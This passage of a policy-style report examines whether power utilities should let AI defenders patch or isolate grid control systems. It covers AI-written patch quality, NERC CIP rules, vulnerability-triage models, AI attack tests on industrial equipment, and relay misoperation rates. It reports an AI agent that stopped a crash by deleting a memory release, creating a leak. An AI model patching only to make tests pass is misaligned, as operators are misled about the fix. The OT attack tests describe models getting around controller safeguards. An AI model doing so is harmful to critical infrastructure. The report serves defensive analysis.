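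A few patches introduced new bugs. One flaw caused systemd to release the same memory twice, and an agent fixed it by deleting an instruction that releases memory. This stopped the crash but created a leak, meaning the program gradually accumulates memory it no longer needs. A test lasting minutes rarely reveals a leak, but a control-center server may run for months between restarts.

Generating all these patches cost $341 in model fees, while checking them took two person-weeks. Few utilities could do the checking themselves. To check the fix for one Wireshark flaw, for instance, a reviewer had to know which of two packet lengths the program had verified and which the sender had only declared.

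Waiting for the next planned outage doesn't necessarily help with such faults. If both the developers' tests and the utility's tests miss a fault, the utility will install the faulty patch whether or not it waits, so the fault doesn't count toward *q* in the break-even formula.

The finalists' full systems correctly patched 16 flaws that neither agent could. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

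### Newer models and harder flaws

In mid-2026 the security team at 1Password, which makes a password manager, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on six recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux and Google Chrome. The team chose flaws whose official fixes required changes in several places. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports on 6,080 patches, after excluding 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked up the official fix:

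| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without other harmful changes | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behavior | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the models had accurate information about the flaw and its fix, and fell to 15% when the information was wrong. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile. One flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, let user input reach a component that executes expressions. The models often filtered out particular characters, but an attacker might find others that the filter misses. The correct fix was to replace the component with a restricted one.

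The 26% is a rough figure because the two models graded their own and each other's patches, as Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet explain in the full paper, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), lists several limitations that the paper itself reports. The automatic grades matched human review only 65.9% of the time, and the study had no comparison group of human programmers. On the Linux flaw, 248 of 783 patches contained an off-by-one error, and the graders caught only 24 of them. The kernel's maintainers had made the same error in their first fix, so human-written patches aren't a perfect standard either.

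1Password also acknowledges that its cost limits and default settings may have held the models back. The result is best read as a warning about relying on models to patch difficult flaws with little help. It probably applies less to a routine missing bounds check, which even the early-2025 agents could often repair.

An attempt cost less than $3 on average, so money is unlikely to limit how many patches a defender can write. Anthropic runs Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in widely used software, and said in May that progress was now limited by how quickly people could "verify, disclose, and patch." In feedback to 1Password, Anthropic recommended running patches to check them instead of just inspecting them, and keeping domain experts as the final reviewers.

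Maintainers have accepted fixes from laboratories and research groups. FuzzingBrain, whose system came fourth in the AI Cyber Challenge, found three flaws in the data library Apache Avro, and the project merged fixes for all three. Calculating a success rate would also require a count of the patches that maintainers turned down.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes enter its code, and they usually require more than passing tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had maintainers review changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work in response to criticism, so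 METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

Tests can also reject a correct patch. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that some of the benchmark's tests were too narrow or too wide, and that models had seen some of the problems during training. A score based on tests alone can therefore be too low or too high.

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark to test whether a project's maintainer would merge an agent's change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the grading, which combines tests hidden from the agent with criteria that maintainers wrote. These cover correct behavior and damage to existing functions, as well as style and the project's conventions.

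Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, added security patches and larger tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Grok 4.7 at 28.6%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for a newer model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and the rest get credit according to how many criteria they meet, so these scores are not acceptance rates. If every task counts equally, the share of changes that cleared every blocking criterion is at least as high as the score. Some of the failures would also involve design issues that make no difference to an operator. The score covers all kinds of programming, and a model could do better or worse on security patches alone.

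A utility can't take its *q* from any of these studies, but the error rates they found are far higher than the 2% of broken patches that Shellphish measured in its own testing in 2016. Without better evidence about a particular defender, it seems prudent to assume that a third to a half of its unreviewed patches for difficult flaws are faulty, although many of the faults would never cause an outage.

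### What a machine-checked proof adds

A formal proof can cover every possible input to a program, while a test covers only the inputs it tries. Someone writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must or must not do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, in a language that a separate program can check step by step. If the checker accepts the proof, nobody has to trust its author.

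Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). In some cases, Claude first had to patch bugs it found. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google testing project that the AI Cyber Challenge also used as the basis for its tasks.

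EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 small test programs, which call the libraries, exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. If a defender patches a buffer overflow in one of these libraries, replaying the attack shows only that one malicious file no longer works. A new proof would show that no file under 64 MB can crash the test program, so attempting one would expose many incomplete fixes.

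The same proof would not expose the patch that rewrote symbolic links, because a program can unpack links incorrectly, or even refuse every file, and still exit normally. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the point holds for patches. An operator would like a proof that the patched program behaves exactly like the old one on every harmless input, but someone would still have to specify which inputs count as harmless.

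The 123-library proofs also assume a simplified model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, whereas x86 processors are far more common. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 have since published the first machine-checked proof covering a complete x86 Linux program, as Leip (2026) describes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*.

Both projects prove properties of the compiled program, so the proofs hold even if the compiler has bugs. This could suit utilities that lack the source code for their equipment. But neither project covers a programmable controller driving real machinery, where a correct command to close a valve can still come too late. Every patch also produces a new program that needs its own proof.

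### From accepted code to a running control system

Merging a patch into a software library doesn't update the substation equipment that uses it. If a gateway's firmware contains the library, the vendor has to release new firmware with the fix, and the utility then has to wait for a planned outage to install it. That can take weeks, whereas the AI Cyber Challenge gave systems six or 12 hours per project.

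In the meantime, the published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. When Anthropic tested how well its models could turn recent patches into attacks, Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from eight of 18 Firefox patches and complete attacks from eight of 21 patches to the Windows kernel, for which it had no source code. A real attacker would still have to find targets and deliver the exploit without being detected. Even so, *p* in the break-even formula rises as soon as the fix becomes public, often before a utility can install it. Defenders that publish correct patches faster could therefore leave utilities exposed to more known flaws at once, unless vendors and utilities also speed up.

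For much of a utility's operational technology, an automated defender would install patches that a vendor has written and tested, so how often the code is wrong would depend on the vendor's process. The defender can still choose the wrong firmware version for a device or restart a machine that the control room needs at that moment. None of the contests or benchmarks measured how often defenders make these mistakes.

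## What must a power utility do before it changes a control system?

A North American utility must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards when it installs a vendor's patch on an important grid computer. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards. In the United States, they become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and utilities that violate them can face fines.

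The standards leave room for automation. They set deadlines and require a person's approval at a few points and records at nearly every step. The versions now in force are CIP-004-7 for personnel, CIP-005-7 for network access, CIP-007-6 for patching and other system security, and CIP-010-4 for configuration changes. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), an order issued in March, approved 11 new standards and the retirement of the versions they replace. The new standards take effect on April 1, 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). In *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), Morgan Lewis expects the largest operational changes in CIP-007 and CIP-010, so a utility buying an automated defender now should check its plans against both the current and new versions.

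The duties also depend on how much a system's failure could harm the grid. The patching rule covers high-impact systems, such as those in the largest control centers, and medium-impact ones, such as those in major substations. It exempts companies that have only low-impact systems. Systems at wind and solar sites like those attacked in Poland would probably count as low-impact. FERC (2026) has separately approved stronger protections for low-impact systems.

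Suppose a vendor releases a security patch on March 2 for the software on two high-impact control-center servers, one active and one on standby. The utility finished its last review of new patches on March 1.

### Finding out whether the patch applies

NERC's *CIP-007-6* requires the utility to list the sources it watches for patches and to evaluate new ones at least every 35 calendar days, so the utility must evaluate this patch by April 5. The evaluation determines whether the patch applies to equipment the utility owns. Software can do this by comparing the vendor's notice with an inventory, and nobody has to sign the result. The standard also allows another party to carry out the evaluation on the utility's behalf. An auditor wants the list of sources and a dated record of the evaluation.

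In *CIP-007-6 R2 Security Patch Management*, a presentation from the regional body that monitors compliance in Texas, Rosemond (2026) recommends peer reviews and tools that automatically log evaluation dates. In *A Machine Learning-based Approach for Automated Vulnerability Remediation Analysis*, Zhang, Huff and colleagues surveyed utilities, and all 16 that responded analyzed vulnerabilities and patches manually. About 60% handled more than 3,000 vulnerabilities a year, and half spent more than 400 person-hours a month on the work. The survey predates current AI models, so some of these utilities may have automated the work since.

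### Installing it or planning a delay

The utility must, within 35 days of finishing the evaluation (by May 10 in this example), install the patch, write a dated mitigation plan or revise an existing one. A mitigation plan describes what the utility will do about the flaw and when. By May 10 the patch has been public for 69 days, and attackers could have been studying it the whole time.

The plan doesn't need a calendar date. NERC's guidance accepts "at next scheduled outage of at least two days duration" and sets no maximum delay, because changing a running system carries its own risk. Utilities may also refuse changes during high demand or threatening weather. If the next suitable outage is seven months away, the utility can leave the patch uninstalled until then and still comply with the standard.

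A utility that delays a patch must still do something about the flaw. Alrich (2017), a consultant who writes about the CIP standards, describes a utility whose auditor was not satisfied with a plan that only explained the delay and promised to install the patch later. Under a better plan, the utility might disable the vulnerable service or block connections to it until October. One such step can cover several flaws. An automated defender could take that step quickly, but disabling a service that the control room uses would cause the same kind of outage as a bad patch.

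Software could also draft the plan, and the standard doesn't require a signature on a new one. But later revisions and extensions need approval from the CIP Senior Manager (the executive the utility must name as responsible for its CIP program) or a delegate, so a defender can't extend its own deadline. ReliabilityFirst's *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2018), from another regional body, recommends more management review than the standard requires.

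An auditor wants the dated plan and proof that the utility carried it out. For an installed patch, the proof might be an export from the patching tool showing the installation date and the new software version. Rosemond, in *Security Patch Management*, suggests logging installations automatically to reduce administrative errors. A well-built automated defender could keep such a log, which would make this part of compliance easier.

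A post on Energy Central, a power industry website, objects that the rule ignores how much risk each patch removes. Staff can't skip a patch for a minor flaw to spend the time on a more dangerous flaw that the rule doesn't cover. The European Union's NIS2 Directive, adopted in 2022, requires energy companies to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures, including handling vulnerabilities, but sets no 35-day deadline. Companies' management bodies must approve and oversee those measures. A European utility has more freedom to set priorities but may have to defend its judgment afterward, while an American utility can show that it met its deadlines.

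### Authorizing and testing the change

CIP-010-4 requires the utility to keep a baseline record of each system's operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches. Installing a patch changes the baseline. Another post on Energy Central explains that the utility has to track each change, show that someone authorized it and update the baseline. The update is due within 30 days of the change. Software can do all of this except authorize the change.

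Under the standard, the utility decides who may authorize a change, and an electronic approval in a change-management system is acceptable evidence of authorization. The standard doesn't specify whether a manager could approve a whole class of patches in advance and let a defender install them as they arrive. A utility that wants to do this should probably ask its regional body first. On high-impact systems, the utility must also check for unauthorized baseline changes at least every 35 days and investigate any it finds, including any patch the defender wasn't authorized to install.

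If the vendor provides a way to do so, the utility must also check that the patch comes from the vendor and that nobody has altered it. Fortress Information Security's *A Guide for Streamlining CIP-007 and CIP-010 Compliance* lists this check among the steps before installation. Software does it well by verifying a digital signature. But a valid signature doesn't show that the patch works, and the file that caused the CrowdStrike outage was an unaltered one from CrowdStrike itself.

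For high-impact systems, the utility must test the change before installing it, wherever technically feasible, and document the results and any differences between the test environment and the real one. The required test covers security controls, such as whether a patch has reopened a closed network port, so a patch could pass and still stop the server from sending commands to breakers. Utilities test operational functions like this for their own reasons, so the fault rate *q* in the break-even formula can't be calculated from compliance records alone.

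CIP-007-6 is more permissive about containment. NERC's guidance lets utilities configure antivirus products to remove or quarantine malicious code automatically, which is act-and-report authority. NERC also warns that immediate removal can threaten availability and that locking an account may stop a task the grid needs. Accounts aren't part of the CIP-010 baseline, so disabling one doesn't change it, and a utility could let a defender disable accounts with much less paperwork than unattended patching would require.

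The same standard requires a process for testing and installing the updates that antivirus products use to recognize malware. NERC suggests minimal testing for some workstations that handle portable media and thorough testing where a false alarm could harm availability. To follow this advice, a utility needs a product that lets it hold these updates back from its control servers.

### People, accounts and connections

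Before anyone can install the patch, the utility must have approved their access. CIP-004-7 requires training at least every 15 months and a check of identity and seven years of criminal history. Someone must authorize electronic access based on need, and the utility must compare active access with its authorization records every quarter. When an employee leaves, the utility has 24 hours to remove their remote access. Software can make the quarterly comparison, send reminders and disable accounts. An auditor wants the training dates, proof of the background check and the authorization.

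These rules concern people, and a utility can't check software for a criminal history. An automated defender would normally run under a system account, which runs a service and which no person logs in to. The risk then comes from whoever can give the defender instructions. A vendor's engineer who can order it to replace a file on a control server can effectively replace that file. A careful utility would screen and authorize the engineer as if the engineer had an account on the server.

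CIP-005-7 requires the utility to set up an electronic perimeter around its important systems. A person connecting from outside must go through an intermediate machine, with encryption and at least two forms of authentication. The utility must also be able to see when a vendor is connected and to disconnect them. Software can enforce all of this, but people have to decide which connections to permit and record why each is necessary. An auditor would look at the firewall rules, the reasons for them and evidence that the utility can end a vendor session.

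An AI defender that a vendor runs from its own cloud doesn't fit neatly into these categories. NERC defines interactive remote access as access by a person and excludes communication between machines, so the rule requiring two forms of authentication may not apply. The rules on identifying and ending vendor connections do cover communication between machines. These rules matter more for a defender that acts in seconds, because an employee may notice a bad action only after it has happened.

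The utility also has to patch the defender itself. CIP-007-6 covers authentication servers and systems that monitor logs and raise alerts when they protect high- or medium-impact systems, and the server that manages a defender would probably be covered too. If the defender runs in a vendor's cloud, the utility might have to produce patching and access records for computers it doesn't own.

### Why the patch may still have to wait

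Even after the paperwork is done, the utility may be unable to install the patch. Control-system vendors often test operating-system patches with their own software before customers install them. IEC 62443-2-3, an international technical report on patching industrial systems, assigns this testing to suppliers and defines a file format for publishing the results. An automated defender could read the file and hold back any patch the vendor hasn't cleared.

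Maintenance schedules cause more delay. Zhang and colleagues found that utilities install urgent patches quickly but usually install the rest on a regular schedule, such as once a quarter. When staff need to address a flaw on a machine they can't stop, they reduce the exposure first and patch later.

A utility with a redundant pair of servers can patch sooner. Staff patch the standby server, make it the active one, watch it for a while and then patch the other. Software can run this sequence, but the control room has no backup while either server is out of service. The watching period also has to be long enough to reveal slow faults. If the patch contains a memory leak like the one an AI agent introduced into systemd, both servers may have it before anyone notices.

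Test systems don't fully reproduce conditions in the field. A utility may have one gateway of each model on a bench and hundreds in the field, with different firmware versions, settings and communication links. The bench also can't easily reproduce the load on a control center during a storm. An automated defender could at least compare each field device with the tested one and install the patch only where they match. People would then handle the unusual devices, which are probably the most likely to fail.

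Some devices can't be patched. CIP-007-6 requires utilities to track patches only for devices that can be updated and have a patch source. A controller may therefore drop out of the 35-day cycle when its vendor stops supporting it, even though its flaws remain. A defender's ability to write or install patches doesn't help with these devices. The utility can isolate them or monitor their traffic, but NERC warns that even these compensating measures need considerable care on unsupported equipment.

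### A model trained on a utility's own decisions

Zhang, Huff and colleagues, mostly at the University of Arkansas, tested whether software could decide how urgently to act on each flaw, a decision that comes in the middle of this process. One unnamed US electric utility gave them two years of records, covering 3,476 vulnerabilities from June 2016 to May 2017 and 3,660 from 2018. For each, the utility's staff had chosen to patch immediately, reduce the risk immediately and patch later, or wait for the next scheduled cycle.

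The researchers trained a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a series of simple tests. It might first check whether attack code exists for the flaw, then whether people log in to the affected machine. The researchers gave it 16 pieces of information about each case, including the flaw's severity score, whether an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network, whether the machine was reachable from outside, and how much the utility needed the machine to stay available. They sorted the machines into 43 groups with similar functions to avoid describing each one separately.

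They trained the tree on a random 70% of each year's records and tested it on the rest:

| Measure | 2016–17 data | 2018 data |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision as staff | 97.02% | 98.82% |
| Deferred a patch when staff had acted immediately | 1.24% | 1.09% |

Local knowledge of the machines mattered a great deal. Agreement on the first data set fell to 83.78% when the model had only the public information about each flaw. A utility should therefore be wary of a defender that ranks patches only by published severity scores.

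The second row of the table counts missed urgent cases as a share of all decisions, so it understates the share of urgent cases the model missed. A version given only information about the machines wrongly deferred 27.15% of all cases, so at least about that share was urgent. On that basis, the full model missed at most about one urgent case in 22, which would still be around 43 wrongly deferred vulnerabilities a year at this utility.

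The model also gave a confidence value and a short reason for each decision. If staff had checked and corrected the decisions with a confidence below 0.9, about 10% of the total, agreement would have risen above 99% in both years. In a separate trial, an operator checked 100 decisions using the reasons. The reasons were sufficient in 98 cases, one decision was wrong, and one reason was inadequate. Each check took 28.8 seconds on average, compared with seven minutes to work through the full information.

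Agreement with past decisions shows that software can reproduce this utility's habits quickly and consistently, but not that those habits were good. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the staff's decisions might not have been correct. Most of the disagreements arose because staff had treated identical cases differently. When the researchers removed the minority decisions from each group of identical cases, about 3% of the first data set, agreement rose to 99.8%. But that assumes the majority was right, and the one employee who patched early may have noticed something the others missed.

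A random split makes the test easier, because similar cases from the same month can appear in both the training and the test data. The researchers also ran a more realistic test. They trained the model on a checked 10% of the previous six months' records, about 180, and used it to predict the next month's decisions. Agreement varied by month but stayed high even with so few training records, so the staff were probably following a few fairly simple rules.

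To judge whether the decisions were right, a utility would need to know whether attackers exploited flaws that staff had left for later and whether urgent patches caused outages. The model's training data included neither outcome, and none of its 16 inputs described the quality of the patch. It could therefore recommend installing a defective patch immediately and match the decision of staff who had made the same mistake. The study supports letting software sort the queue while people make the final decision, as the researchers intended.

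*Dynamic Risk-Aware Patch Scheduling*, another Arkansas paper, by Zhang and Li, avoids copying human judgment. It measures the risk from each flaw as its impact multiplied by the chance that attack code exists, added up over the time the flaw stays open. In one example, flaw A has an impact of 8 and takes two days to patch, while flaw B has an impact of 7 and takes one day. Patching B first gives a total risk of 19.8, compared with 26.1 for patching A first, despite B's lower impact, because B takes less time to patch and its chance of exploitation was rising faster. This method doesn't need staff to have been right in the past, but it needs good forecasts of when attack code will appear.

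### How quickly attacks develop

Those forecasts are getting harder to make. Zhang and Li collected 67,965 vulnerabilities from a public database in June 2019. About 68% had no known attack code. Another 25% already had attack code when the vulnerability was published, so even a patch installed that day would have come after it. For the remaining 6%, attack code appeared later, and in nearly half of those cases it took 100 days or more. A 69-day limit would have been fast enough for the flaws that took that long. Anthropic's tests showed that AI models can now turn a published patch into working attack code, so fewer flaws are likely to stay unexploited for 100 days.

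Whether a plan to delay a patch until the next outage is sound depends on how far away the outage is. In the break-even example from the Cyber Grand Challenge discussion, with unreliable patches on a single server, installing immediately was worthwhile if the chance of an attack before the next outage exceeded 4%. Suppose the chance of an attack is 0.1% each day, a figure invented for illustration. If the outage is 30 days away, the chance of an attack before then is about 3%, and the utility should wait. If it is five months away, the chance is about 14%, and the utility should install the patch now.

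In autumn 2026, the consulting company Booz Allen tested how quickly AI agents can move through industrial equipment. It built an isolated copy of a manufacturing plant in Virginia, with hundreds of office and industrial devices, real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* that frontier models achieved all eight of the company's goals after receiving the network boundaries but no engineering documents. In the last test, a model moved the arm. The rules required a person to approve any physical action beforehand.

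In one run, a model went from breaching the outer perimeter to acting inside the control network in just over 16 minutes, a figure also given in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026). That figure excludes the time an attacker would need to breach the perimeter, and one run is weak evidence of the typical time. Firewalls and other security tools slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and a local setting blocked a motor from starting remotely, but the models often found a way around such obstacles. Booz Allen sells cyber defenses, so it benefits from alarming results.

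In a slower test in September, researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an existing exploit from one model of WAGO controller to another. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the work took hours and ended by permanently disabling the device. That result might be enough for an attacker who only wanted to stop a pump, though not for a spy who wanted to stay hidden.

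The security company Frenos tested attack planning alone. It gave ten models information about industrial targets and had them make 2,520 attempts at complete attack plans. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models succeeded about 90% of the time, while three others that the researchers also considered frontier models succeeded 17.9% to 31.9% of the time. The best foreign model with openly available weights succeeded 36.2% of the time. Frenos did not name the models, and a plan that looks correct may fail on real equipment. The spread in success rates suggests that an attacker's speed depends heavily on which model they can get.

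*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that AI models' performance kept rising as they used more computing, with no sign of leveling off. The institute tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on attacks against two simulated networks, including a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

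The 16 minutes and the 69 days measure different things. Patching closes a way in before an attack begins, so installing a patch in one day instead of 69 does not stop an intruder who is already inside. Stopping that intruder requires containment, where a delay of minutes matters. Booz Allen's *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* describes a simulated attack on an office network in which the automated attacker took control of the network's accounts in six minutes, while defenders needed 45 minutes to get from the first alert to the incident commander's approval. If those 45 minutes are typical, a defender that waits for approval would also have been too late in the 16-minute run. The Booz Allen tests are thus a better argument for letting a defender isolate machines without approval than for letting it install patches.

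### Patches do not fix weak passwords

In Booz Allen's tests, the models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own communication methods. The attacker in Poland also logged in to gateways with a default password. If intruders don't need a software flaw, a utility could install every patch within an hour and still lose control of its equipment. On this view, operators should change their passwords and take devices off the internet before they consider giving an AI defender privileged access.

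Recent attacks give this objection some support. In 2026, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states, causing pressure loss and flooding. *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a joint government warning in August about attacks on Siemens controllers. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the attackers used an AI-written script against a device that played a key role in the water attacks. Experts told Sabin that AI was mainly reducing the time and expertise needed to exploit existing weaknesses. Sabin also describes a British power plant that shut down for four days after an intrusion, although the wider electricity supply was unaffected.

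Patching still matters because attackers will use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit. Passwords and exposed devices are easy targets today, but the models in Booz Allen's laboratory also linked equipment to known flaws and wrote working exploits. If utilities fix their passwords but leave known flaws unpatched for seven months, attackers have a reason to switch to those flaws. Patching also limits what an attacker can do after logging in with a stolen password, since many flaws let an ordinary user become an administrator.

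The objection is still right that a utility should start with exposed devices and default passwords. A defender can look for them with little more than read access, and with far less risk than patching. Fixing them is harder. CIP-007-6 already requires utilities to change default passwords where the device allows it. But if another system logs in to a gateway with the old password, changing it can cut the control room off from a substation. A utility should therefore test password changes as carefully as it tests patches, and a defender that makes those changes on its own needs privileged access too.

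## Which automatic actions do grid operators already allow?

Grid operators already let machines disconnect power lines, generators and customers without human approval, because a short circuit can destroy a transformer or destabilize a region before a person has read the alarm. These machines have act-and-report authority over far more important equipment than an office server, and they misoperate fairly often. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) reports 19,370 operations of grid protection equipment in North America in 2024 and 1,085 misoperations, a rate of 5.6%. A company selling an AI defender could fairly ask why its product should have to have a lower error rate.

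### Protective relays

A protective relay measures the voltage and current on a line, transformer or generator. When the measurements indicate a fault, such as a tree touching a line, the relay signals a circuit breaker to open. The relay responds within milliseconds, and the breaker usually opens within about a tenth of a second.

One common type, the distance relay, divides voltage by current. The result, in ohms, shows roughly how far away a fault is, because each mile of line adds a known amount. Suppose a 345-kilovolt line measures 40 ohms from end to end. In normal operation, with about 200,000 volts between each wire and the ground and 500 amperes flowing, the relay calculates 400 ohms and does nothing. A short circuit halfway along the line lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the ratio falls to about 20 ohms. An engineer might set the relay to trip immediately below 32 ohms,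 which covers 80% of the line. If the fault is farther away, the relay might be set to wait about a third of a second before tripping, so that a relay closer to the fault can clear it first.

Engineers work out these settings on a computer model of the network. Technicians then test the relay by feeding it artificial voltages and currents and checking when it trips. NERC's maintenance standard, PRC-005, allows at most six years between tests for most relays and 12 for digital ones that monitor their own condition. Under another standard, PRC-004, a utility has 120 days after its breaker opens to determine whether its protection equipment misoperated. Once it finds a cause, it has 60 days to either write a plan to correct it or explain why it won't.

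A relay can work as set and still do harm. On August 14, 2003, a relay in Ohio opened a heavily loaded line that had no fault, because high current and low voltage had brought the ratio of voltage to current into the range that normally indicates a distant short circuit. Losing that line helped turn a local problem into a blackout affecting about 50 million people. NERC later required utilities to set relays to allow for heavy loads.

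### Remedial action schemes

A remedial action scheme protects a wider area by disconnecting generation or customers according to preset rules. Suppose two lines together carry 1,500 megawatts from a remote power station, and each can safely carry 1,000. If one line trips, the scheme shuts down a 500-megawatt generator almost at once so that the other line doesn't overload. Engineers simulate possible outages beforehand and decide which ones should trigger the scheme.

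NERC's PRC-012 standard requires the owner of such a scheme to send the design to the reliability coordinator, the organization that oversees the grid in that region, for review before the scheme enters service. Planners must re-examine the scheme at least every five years, since a new line or power station can invalidate the original calculations. The owner must test the scheme at least every six years, or every 12 if its possible impact is limited, and analyze every occasion when it acted or should have acted.

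Under-frequency load shedding follows a similar principle, although NERC regulates it separately. When demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency falls below 60 hertz. If it drops to preset levels, relays disconnect blocks of customers until it recovers. In the disturbances that NERC analyzed for 2024, the frequency stayed at least a third of a hertz above the first of those levels. Engineers therefore have few real operations to learn from, and their confidence in load shedding comes mostly from simulation and testing.

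### What the misoperation rate counts

A misoperation can be a failure to trip, a late trip or an unnecessary trip. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* found that unnecessary trips are by far the largest group. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) explains that NERC calculates the misoperation rate by dividing misoperations by all protection system operations, so the long periods in which a relay correctly does nothing don't count.

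This choice of denominator matters when a utility compares a relay with an AI defender. Suppose a defender examines a million events, isolates 50 machines and is wrong about ten of them. Its vendor could divide the ten errors by the million events and report an error rate of 0.001%, but a relay engineer would divide them by the 50 isolations and get 20%.

The misoperation rate can rise even as the grid improves. In NERC's northeastern region, it rose from 8.3% in 2023 to 12.3% in 2024. Misoperations increased from 145 to 191, partly because of flooding and partly because some equipment misoperated again before its owner finished fixing it. Operations also fell from 1,752 to 1,559, which NERC attributes to causes such as better weather and tree trimming. A utility judging an automated defender should therefore look at the counts as well as the percentage.

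Regional figures for 2025 are in the same range as the 2024 total. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) puts the Texas misoperation rate at 6.0%, up from 4.6% the year before. WECC, the regional body for the western grid, reported 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations, or 4.3%, in the last quarter. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* projected a Midwest rate similar to the previous year's rate of nearly 6%.

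Human error causes many misoperations. In 2024, incorrect settings caused 26% of misoperations across North America, and mistakes that staff left behind after working on the equipment caused another 9%. Design and logic errors bring the human share to 43%. An AI defender will also have settings that staff can get wrong, such as a list of machines it must never isolate.

Reviewing every operation doesn't always reveal why a misoperation occurred. In Texas, 17% of the misoperations in 2025 had an unknown cause, and utilities had completed or begun corrective work on only about 70% of that year's misoperations. Misoperations can also be serious. Of the 60 transmission disturbances that met NERC's criteria for analysis in 2024, 34 involved a misoperation. NERC (2026) plans a yearly report examining such events in depth, the first due by the end of 2026.

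### Why relays earn more trust than an AI defender

Planners design the grid to keep running after the sudden loss of any single line or generator, so customers usually notice nothing when one relay trips unnecessarily. A missed trip, however, can destroy equipment or spread the fault. Because a missed trip can do so much more harm than an unnecessary one, the break-even formula for patches would also favor letting relays trip automatically, even with an error rate of one in 18. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) warns that misoperations can still cascade into a loss of supply, which is why the regions keep trying to reduce them.

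A relay can also take only a few actions. It can open a breaker and perhaps close it again, and an engineer can work out the consequences of each action beforehand. An AI defender with command-line access can combine thousands of commands, including some that nobody has tried on that machine. Even routine changes to a control system can have surprising effects. NERC describes a company that replaced a failed GPS clock, configured the network time incorrectly and lost all ability to monitor and control its part of the grid.

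Unlike a short circuit, an intruder tries to avoid detection, often by using stolen accounts and ordinary administrative tools, and may also try to provoke the defender into doing something harmful. Engineers can calculate the current that a fault will produce and check a relay against thousands of simulated faults, but they have no comparable theory to predict an intruder's next step or how a language model will respond to an unfamiliar log.

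A relay's operation is also easier to review than a language model's. The relay records the voltages and currents, and an engineer can replay them and expect the same result. A language model can respond differently to the same evidence, and its vendor may have replaced it by the time anyone investigates. A utility can reduce this problem by keeping the version it approved and logging everything the model read. The volume of actions is harder to deal with. Engineers can examine 19,370 relay operations a year because many companies share the work, but a busy automated defender could produce that many actions on one company's network.

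Even simple devices can cause trouble when many of them react the same way. Texas RE describes an incident in Virginia in which data center demand suddenly fell by about 1,500 megawatts after a lightning arrestor failed on a transmission line. The drop caused no significant operating problems, but the American Public Power Association (2026) reports that data centers cut their demand by more than 1,000 megawatts twice in 2025. A utility that installs the same AI defender at every site runs a similar risk, because one misleading signal could trigger every copy.

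### Why operators prefer to watch

Industrial companies have been much slower to automate their response to intruders. *Dispatching advanced and adaptive intrusion responses for IIoT-based system* attributes this mainly to the importance of the equipment, since a wrong step could disrupt a critical process. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, note that security guidelines for OT recommend measures such as separating and monitoring networks but leave the response largely to people.

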